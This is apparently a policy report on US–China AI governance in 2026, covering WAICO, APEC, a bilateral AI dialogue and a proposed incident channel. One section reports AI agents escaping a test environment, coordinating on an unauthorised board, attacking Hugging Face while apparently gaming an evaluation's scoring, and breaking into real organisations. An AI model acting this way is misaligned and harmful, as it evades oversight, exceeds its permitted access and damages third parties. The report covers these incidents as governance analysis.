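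The most promising idea on frontier risk that Graylin heard in Shanghai was an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several people brought it up without prompting, but they linked it to the UN, not to WAICO.

### APEC under Chinese management

APEC gave China a different opportunity, because the United States is a member and American officials would have to respond to China's proposals. The host chooses many of the subjects and organises the meetings, but it cannot bind the other members. Only six of the first 37 WAICO signatories belong to APEC (Brunei, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam), so China could not count on the broad support there that it has among developing countries at the UN.

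In July, Chinese ministries ran a series of APEC meetings on digital technology around the World AI Conference, according to Tanner and colleagues. The industry ministry hosted digital and AI ministers on 23 July and expected them to issue a joint statement. The next day, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, held a forum that it expected to produce an initiative on AI development. A meeting on 25 July was meant to produce another initiative, on using data for economic growth. There were also workshops on public AI literacy and AI in industry.

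No session in that programme has dangerous capabilities in its title. China used its position as host to concentrate on growth and adoption, much as the United States did in the G20 six weeks later. The two governments promote different suppliers and disagree about open models, but each chose a broad agenda that most other members could agree on.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. In his speech, Trump praised "SI" (superintelligence) as the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and claimed that Americans had just invented it. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he said the technology was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that might control or hold back SI.

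APEC has no power to regulate AI, so Trump, like American officials at the UN, was probably objecting to what governments might build later. His remark about bad elements still left room for the coordination on real-world harms that the State Department's Jacob Helberg had suggested in June.

As APEC host, Xi spoke in Shenzhen about solidarity, openness and inclusive development in the region. He made his more specific appeal on AI in a bilateral meeting with Trump, asking for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither news report mentions a leaders' text on AI.

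### An organisation that Washington could join

Any state may join WAICO or ask to observe, so the United States is absent by choice. Its absence fits its general dislike of new bodies for AI governance, and American officials would have even less reason to join one with headquarters in Shanghai. China could have put all its capacity-building through the UN, but it created a second venue, which it hosts and its main rival has not joined. Building this institution gives Beijing some of the advantages of forum shopping, because it can now take a proposal to the UN, WAICO or both. In APEC, where both countries were full members, China's advantage was temporary control of the agenda.

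WAICO could touch on frontier risk through training, standards or advice on open-weight models, but its announced priorities are access and development. The July APEC programme had the same emphasis. The agreement's main provisions, as SESEC describes them, include neither a testing programme nor an emergency contact, so WAICO would still be weak on frontier risk even if the United States joined.

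WAICO has not given American and Chinese officials anything they can act on together. Kenya might provide an indirect link, because it belongs to both WAICO and the institute network. Its experts could use the network's public guidance to train officials from other WAICO countries to test models. They could not share the network's confidential results without the other members' consent, and Washington and Beijing would still need a more direct way to send each other urgent warnings.

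## The direct US–China channel on AI incidents

In 2026, the United States and China began to build a direct channel for quickly warning each other about dangerous AI systems. None of the international bodies they founded or joined provides one. Their officials had held no formal talks on AI for the previous two years.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments published accounts of the talks, but neither announced any concrete cooperation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to setting up a table.

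A clearer result came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement had no way to verify compliance and no comparable rule for other military uses of AI, but it was specific and in writing, so either government could later hold the other to it.

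The officials' talks did not continue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them, given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The change of president does not fully explain the gap, because there was no second round in the last eight months of Biden's term either. When the two governments published their competing doctrines in July 2025, they had no official forum to discuss the dangers both documents mentioned.

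At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Such misuse is the easiest danger for them to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other or admit that its own developers have lost control of a system.

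### The intrusions of summer 2026

That second possibility happened in July, when OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

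On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Later that month OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

The dates only partly support reading the US–China agreement of September as a response to all this. By 21 July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had relayed a Reuters report that the two sides would hold talks before Xi's visit to Washington. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only the day before, and the leaders had already promised talks in May, so the attack is unlikely to have prompted them.

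The intrusions may have had more influence on the incident channel. China's announcement in May mentioned a dialogue but no channel. By September the United States was proposing an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for future talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

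The problem in July was agents that their operators could not control, so Bessent may well have had the Hugging Face attack in mind. But concern about dangerous models was older than the attack. Before the May summit, Geopolitechs had asked whether Anthropic's Mythos model was bringing the two governments back to talks. The AI passages in the governments' September texts also mention no particular attack. The intrusions probably made an incident channel easier to justify, but this is an inference from the order of events and Bessent's choice of subjects.

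### One agreement in two texts

Trade negotiators prepared the agreement when American and Chinese economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports the Chinese commerce ministry's account that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations and immediately held its first session. Some news reports later called the November meeting the first, but the ministry's account of an earlier session explains why both governments referred to a "next" exchange.

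Xi's state visit followed, and each government published its own list of results. The White House published the American list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list's passage on AI. China's State Council published its version the next day, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side.

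| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

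Apart from the name, the texts match almost word for word, so the two sides must have negotiated the wording. Neither text requires a government to send a warning in any particular case, and neither limits what developers may build or release.

The two governments had a small dispute over what to call the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It replied that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to write "AI". By politely declining to adopt the term, the ministry let both governments announce the same agreement at home in their own words.

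The leaders seemed to want different things from the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Kratsios supported the dialogue but repeated his Security Council warning about a drift towards global governance.

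Placing the dialogue within the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents. The Treasury also helps run the scheme under which American developers can show the government some models before release. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and an arrangement for warning of cyberattacks should keep working when the tariff talks go badly. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

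### What a working channel needs

Reporters have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The two governments have to agree in advance on who will use it, when, and what they may tell each other, which is harder than connecting the line.

| Requirement | Problem it solves | What the governments had made public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | A warning reaches someone who can act on it, at any hour | The two ministers who lead the dialogue, but no staff for the channel |
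| Definition of an incident | Both sides know when they are expected to call | "Serious incidents", with no threshold |
| Time limit | The warning arrives while it is still useful | An expectation of prompt warnings, with no deadline |
| Authentication | The receiver can tell that the message is genuine | Nothing |
| Protection of secrets | The sender can give useful details without exposing its own systems | Nothing |

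*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the outset that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this privately. They have good reason to keep the authentication method secret, but publishing a definition of an incident would do little harm and help AI companies know what to report.

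Governments have agreed on such details before. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China both belong. It requires each country to name a contact point that is always available, lists the facts a warning should contain, and lets the sender provide some of them in confidence.

AI incidents are harder to define than releases of radiation. If the threshold is too low, routine faults will fill the channel and officials will stop paying attention, but if it is too high, a government may wait until the damage is obvious. The two sides would also have to decide whether to count an agent that escaped a test but did no harm. Bessent wants either side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would work less well for open-weight models,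 because the developer and Beijing may both be unaware when criminals in a third country run a downloaded Chinese model.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard a deadline would be to meet. OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim went public. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Washington could not have sent an early warning, because it would not have known there was anything to warn about. The channel therefore depends on how quickly companies detect an incident and tell their own governments. Voluntary US guidance from October 2026 on agents that undermine controls includes notifying the government.

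Authentication has to help establish whether a message is true, as well as who sent it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua warns that, because the major powers already distrust each other, they could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A call explaining that an attack came from a runaway model might prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so the other side would need evidence. The most convincing evidence would be logs from the developer's systems, which companies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to hand over.

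Secrecy makes this harder still. A warning that explains how an agent broke in lets the receiver fix the vulnerability, but it also describes a working method of attack. The dispute over distillation will make American agencies even more hesitant to describe how an American model behaved when its safeguards failed. A limited warning could still help by naming the affected network, giving the time of the attack and stating that the sender did not order it, without describing the model.

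Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The dialogue could help build that habit through regular meetings between the people who would send and receive the alerts.

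### Bessent's offer on testing

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to compare ways of keeping human judgement in control of the technology, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

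This goes further than the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views. It also concerns testing early enough to change what is released, whereas CAISI tests Chinese models too late for that. If a Chinese developer learned a better way to find dangerous cyber skills in a model before releasing it, it could delay the model or strengthen its safeguards, which would also benefit American companies and networks.

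Discussing "best practices" could add to the institute network's public guidance if officials compare how long their developers test a model before release, which results would make them delay it, and how they check that a model is not performing badly on purpose. Bessent did not offer to share results on unreleased models, and American companies would probably object if he did.

Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from comparing practice to agreeing on obligations. Such talks would be much harder for an administration that rejects international constraints on its companies, though each government could write these obligations into its own law without creating a common regulator.

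It is unclear who would do the technical work. Neither Bessent nor He runs a testing institute, and the public statements do not assign roles to CAISI or to the Chinese institutions behind CnAISDA. Bessent also tempered expectations, saying that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences and that their interests would not always align, according to Zaobao's *贝森特：美中在AI合作与竞争中须清醒认识彼此分歧*.

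### Shenzhen and the unwritten military understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and Washington had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the same summit he said he opposed "globalist regulation", so he presumably meant rules that each country makes for itself.

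A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

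A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its own target and air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule about "major" operations would cover neither, and would forbid letting a machine start a war, which no government is known to want. Involvement can also range from planning an attack to approving a recommendation that an officer has had ten seconds to read.

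The public has only one minister's spoken summary of what Trump and Xi agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi's appeal to Trump to keep AI under human control does not mention military decisions. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

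The nuclear statement of November 2024 covered much less, but it is more useful as a commitment because both governments put it in writing in the same words. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He noted that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. He also thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a practical next step for the two governments. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue cannot do this for them because both exclude military AI.

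### Whether the November exchange took place

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. The White House fact sheet seemed to refer to the Shenzhen summit, which is how The Korea Times read it, and Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue. But Chinese-language reports describe a separate meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams were still working out the agenda and participants, partly online. A caption in Abiri's commentary, published five days after the leaders met, still described the next exchange as due that month.

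It is unclear whether officials met on 27 November. If they did not, the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen would still satisfy the American wording, which called only for an "exchange". But it would be a poor substitute for a working session, because the leaders also discussed trade, energy and Iran in that hour and had no time to define an incident or compare test methods.

### The chip rule of 16 November

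Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips with an interim rule that increases scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. The rule also restricts Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely by renting computing power in data centres abroad. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence, although Bessent said it had ordered few.

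The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with He Lifeng. He Lifeng leads for China on trade as well as AI, so the same two men have to manage both the dispute and the cooperation.

Bessent sees no contradiction between the two. He argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that competition does not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. This is reasonable up to a point, since rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline through much worse disputes. The US–China dialogue survived at least its first test, the dispute over the chip rule.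 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still promised more cooperation on AI.

The channel could still fail a later test. The Straits Times quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero, who thinks Beijing needs to stop a spiral of further export controls and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. If China comes to value the AI dialogue mainly as a way to slow those controls, it may lose interest when they keep coming. Washington could also suspend the talks to punish China for retaliating. Both governments could reduce this danger by giving the incident channel its own staff and promising in writing to keep it open during trade disputes.

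The rule may also make the talks on testing harder, because the two sides would be exchanging methods for testing powerful models while one tries to limit the other's ability to build them. Chinese officials might suspect that American safety standards are another form of export control, and American officials might worry that better testing methods would also help Chinese developers improve their models.

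### Beijing's answer on the UN

On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue marked a change in China's position, since a two-country mechanism looked closer to the model Washington prefers. The reporter also asked whether such a mechanism could be a sufficient framework for global AI governance.

Guo answered neither question directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel, then said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through the dialogue. He called it "an important pathway" for developing AI for good, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He also described it as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries, a goal closer to foreign policy than to AI governance.

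The contradiction is smaller than the reporter implied. A main channel need not be the only one, and China's 2025 action plan did not assign emergency response to the UN. But Beijing now discusses its most urgent AI risks with the United States alone. This is awkward for a government that criticises "small circles", and Chinese diplomats at the UN will have to explain to developing countries why those countries are not included.

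The United States has also shifted its position slightly by agreeing to discuss AI risks with China, which its action plan treats as the main adversary. Kratsios's warning about drift suggests that the administration accepts the talks because they create no institution and give no third country a say.

### Two governments and no intermediary

The United States and China both chose this channel freely and had alternatives. Two days before the White House announced it, Sam Altman had asked the Security Council for something similar that all governments could use. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on is only for the two of them. Australia, whose health statistics database an OpenAI agent had entered, would still have to rely on Washington to tell it about the next intrusion.

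The dialogue's agenda focuses more directly on frontier risk than that of any other venue. Bessent has named subjects including uncontrollable agents, the spread of weapons capabilities and testing before release. The dialogue also brings together the two governments with authority over most of the leading developers. In principle, it could lead to a limit that both enforce at home, though neither has proposed one there.

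The officials exchanged views in September and have promised to share testing practices, but they have announced no joint method, test result or warning. The most useful result so far is that each government knows which minister to call. A call between ministers can calm a crisis that has become public, but it may come too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days and ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

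## Does the split over venues weaken cooperation on frontier risk?

The direct channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out about 190 other governments. Those governments might have done better if the United States and China had put the same effort into a body that every country can join, though the two might have agreed on nothing there.

### Three positions

Some authors think the split is harmful. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, warned of two drawbacks when many bodies share a subject and none is in charge. The bodies may duplicate work and still leave gaps, and dissatisfied governments can more easily forum-shop or found new bodies that undermine the old ones. Klein and Patrick thought this second problem especially common between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China, and cited cyberspace as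 a cautionary example of how fragmented governance can become.

Both drawbacks have since appeared in AI. CAICT's initiative at the ITU overlaps with the guidance from the network of testing institutes, since both deal with evaluating models. Military AI is one of the gaps, because the UN's panel and Dialogue both leave it out. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised also saw a risk that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a contest between two camps.

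Klein and Patrick also stress the opposite case, that having many bodies does little harm or even helps. Assessing scientific evidence takes different members and skills from spreading access to AI or regulating its military use, so a division of labour makes sense. Governments can include every country on one subject and only a few capable partners on another where speed matters. They can also start with non-binding principles instead of waiting years for a treaty. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, adds that when a quarrel between great powers blocks one body, governments can keep working in the others. The testing institutes' record supports this view, since ten governments agreed on guidance in under two years and would probably have needed longer if China had taken part.

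A third position is that the split is a symptom of rivalry over chips and military advantage, and that this rivalry would block cooperation in any venue. The central point appears in an analysis of how to verify AI agreements, published in the online defence journal War on the Rocks: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Taking part in a UN body cannot create that interest either.

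The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party let Chinese companies break them. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is more moderate and advises Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing. It warns that a party could leave a treaty openly, or stay in and break it secretly, and that AI makes both easy.

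The National Institute for Public Policy compares China with Germany after Versailles and with the Soviet Union, but cheating by other governments doesn't show what Beijing intends. The argument also leaves out the Trump administration's opposition to international limits on AI development in general, which means Chinese cheating cannot be the only obstacle. The R Street Institute's advice would still allow the two governments to exchange warnings and testing practices.

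### When both governments want a deal

In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Krasner studied why governments agreed on rules for some kinds of communication and not others. When they only had to avoid an outcome nobody wanted, as with radio frequencies before the 1970s, they agreed with little conflict. When every government preferred some agreement to none but they wanted different ones, conflict was more intense and bargaining power mostly decided the result. Where power was very unequal and governments disagreed on basic principles, they made no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased.

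Sharing incident warnings resembles cases where governments want an agreement but disagree about which one. The invented numbers below illustrate what each party would gain from sharing warnings in each of three venues, compared with no agreement.

| Venue | Washington | Beijing | All other countries | Washington, if warnings cost it 4 | Washington, if warnings cost it 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
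| American-led network that admits China | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| UN | 2 | 5 | 6 | −2 | −4 |
| Two-country channel | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest case leaves out the last two columns and assumes that nobody has thought of a two-country channel. Washington can accept the UN for a certain payoff of 2, or hold out for its own network, which brings 5 if Beijing gives way and nothing if it does not. If Washington puts the chance of Beijing giving way at 50 per cent, holding out is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is more than 2. Beijing makes the same calculation about Washington. Both hold out and get nothing, although either venue would have left both better off. With these numbers, a government holds out whenever it thinks the other's chance of giving way is above 40 per cent (2 ÷ 5).

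A two-country channel worth 3 to each government ends this deadlock. Holding out is worth only 2.5, so both accept the channel. A government would hold out only if it thought the other had a more than 60 per cent chance of yielding (3 ÷ 5), so the compromise works when neither side expects the other to give in soon.

The compromise is the worst of the three agreements for other countries. They would gain 6 from warnings through the UN and 3 through the network, but only 1 through the channel, where they depend on what the two powers choose to tell them. The total gain for everyone is 13 through the UN, 10 through the network and 7 through the channel. So the two governments settle on the agreement with the smallest total benefit, though it still leaves everyone better off than no agreement.

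Bargaining power depends on how well each side can manage without a deal. If Washington could detect most incidents on its own, having no agreement might be worth 2.5 to it instead of 0. It would then refuse a deal at the UN, worth only 2, but still accept the channel. Beijing would have to give up its preferred venue to get an agreement.

Now suppose that warnings also harm Washington by revealing how American models fail. If that harm is 6, a deal in any venue would leave Washington worse off, so it prefers no deal. Moving the talks would not help, as those who see the split as a symptom would expect. The result would be the same if the harm fell on Beijing instead.

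At a cost of 4, however, Washington gains 1 and Beijing gains 2 in Washington's own network, but Washington would lose anywhere else. The choice of venue then decides whether the two reach an agreement at all. Moderate rivalry can therefore make the venue more important, and the venue becomes irrelevant only when rivalry is severe. The September 2026 agreement suggests that both governments still see a gain in exchanging warnings, although neither is known to have sent one yet.

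### Whether the two countries fear the same things

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what governments and companies in the two countries write for domestic audiences, so they left out international declarations. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by risk or governance measure, then graded the overlap between the two countries.

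| Overlap | Risks | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, models that nobody can explain | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

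The two countries agree most on what makes an ordinary product good. Both also worry about chemical, biological and cyber weapons, but they look for different things. CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The Biden administration, in its executive order on AI, asked how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already does. A model that refuses to name a poison might pass CAICT's kind of test and still be able to plan the poison's production.

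Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human control, but much more discussion of these dangers in the United States. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

The areas where the two countries' positions overlap only weakly may matter most for frontier risk. Incident warnings require governments and companies to disclose information, and a cap on the computing power used in training would control inputs. Both countries may fear a dangerous model and still disagree about what its developer should have to disclose or give up.

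The findings are also somewhat dated. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded, although *America's AI Action Plan* kept the concern about cyber, chemical and biological weapons. The researchers resolved disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently they had sorted the passages.

A more recent and more hopeful account is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. It lists four dangers that it says nobody disputes: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems their operators cannot control. It also finds that a Chinese technical framework, South Korean rules and a draft American bill contain similar thresholds for heightened scrutiny, at around 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

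The article overstates the agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability, and the article calls uncontrollable systems the most debated of the four dangers. The American bill was only a discussion draft from two members of Congress. Still, the similar thresholds are useful because they give officials a number to start from if they ever discuss limits.

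### The study that disputes the two-bloc picture

Turobov thinks the focus on Washington and Beijing hides what everyone else is doing. Over two years, researchers on his project at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, APEC, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union. They found that the bodies had similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and cooperation on security, although they had expected the bodies to divide along geopolitical lines.

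Turobov calls this "functional equivalence": different rules can serve the same purpose. For example, APEC economies keep AI decisions accountable by leaving the final say to officials, while ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. Governments that accept such differences do not need a single body or rulebook to cooperate.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) explains the method for 327 of the documents, which APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 issued between 2015 and 2024. A language model did the first sorting by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped those that each body mentioned at least eight times. All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate. "AI risks" and cybersecurity appear on the map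 but not among the ten.

This is good evidence that most governments are not waiting for the United States and China before making ordinary AI policy. It is much weaker evidence about frontier risk, where cooperation depends far more on the two countries with most of the leading developers than on how many bodies agree. Similar priorities in documents also do not show that governments act on them. The 327 documents all predate the competing doctrines that the two governments published in July 2025.

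### What one shared body would change

If the United States and China both participated fully in a single body on frontier risk, the effect would differ across the four tasks that governments cannot manage alone.

Sharing evidence would change least if both governments supported one scientific body. Anyone can already read the UN panel's reports and the *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists wrote without Washington's backing. With joint support, American officials would find it harder to dismiss the body's findings, and the two countries might settle on common terms. But scientists would still see little of what happens inside the companies. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion complained that outsiders know too little about how leading developers reduce risks, beyond what the developers choose to publish.

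The effect on testing would be larger but mixed. Chinese institutes could help write the tests, so that "chemical risk" meant the same thing in Beijing as in London. They might also arrange for foreign testers to examine a Chinese model before its developer released the weights. But the institutes that now form the network would probably still exchange their most sensitive material in a smaller group. The shared body could end up with an exclusive group inside it, which is an argument for keeping some small groups.

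A shared body would help most, in practice, with incident warnings. Reports are hard to compare when governments collect them in different ways. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues, but the United States and China have not published a common one. A shared body could give every country the same definition, reporting form and contact list.

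A general body would probably be too slow to help during an attack. GCSP suggests that companies report a serious incident within about 72 hours, and the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly that long. The body could help other countries fix the same weakness afterwards, but the United States and China would still need their direct channel.

Sitting in the same body would at first do almost nothing to bring about limits on AI development, because neither government has proposed a limit to the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one possible arrangement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. Both governments would have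 to decide to adopt the plan, whichever body they sat in. A body with more member countries would become important later, because a developer could otherwise move its training to a country outside the agreement.

Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion similarly doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. One speaker thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing bodies. This would address the lack of coordination that worried Klein and Patrick, but only if the main players agreed to follow its lead.

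### What third countries lose and gain

Many governments have avoided choosing between the two powers. In 2024, ASEAN agreed to work with the United States on compatible approaches to AI governance, "noted" China's Global AI Governance Initiative without endorsing it, and supported work with India on skills and infrastructure. Turobov and colleagues call this "multi-alignment" and argue that it gives ASEAN influence because neither power can ignore its market. Kazakhstan and Kenya have similarly joined both American-backed and Chinese-led groups.

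Competition can bring these countries better offers. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion said that several companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, or are combining the two. But these countries can still depend on American models even when they have alternatives. After Washington held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

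Each new venue also adds meetings for foreign ministries with few AI specialists. The African Union complained in 2024 that most meetings were held in cities in developed countries, which were expensive to travel to. ASEAN said the same year that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mainly developing countries, were missing from the major AI governance initiatives. These countries were therefore excluded before the present split, and the Global Dialogue has since given them all a seat. But companies and agencies in the United States and China hold most of the early information about the most dangerous models, and a seat in the Dialogue does not give other countries access to it.

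By leaving others out, the two powers may also miss threats that other countries see first. Turobov argues that capable AI on ordinary computers lets criminals anywhere pose a serious threat, so governments need a response spread across many countries. He is right about open-weight models. A security team in Jakarta or Nairobi may be the first to see criminals using one, but it can't report this through the US–China channel.

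### Identical drafts in 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union turned a two-country bargain into the nearly worldwide Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which is meant to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, raised the possibility of the treaty becoming a model for AI within two or three years.

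The talks took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, whose membership followed a US–Soviet agreement endorsed by the UN General Assembly, according to the committee's 1962 report. The two governments submitted competing draft treaties in 1965. On 24 August 1967, they gave the committee separate but identical drafts, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*. They left Article III, on international control, blank because they could not agree on it.

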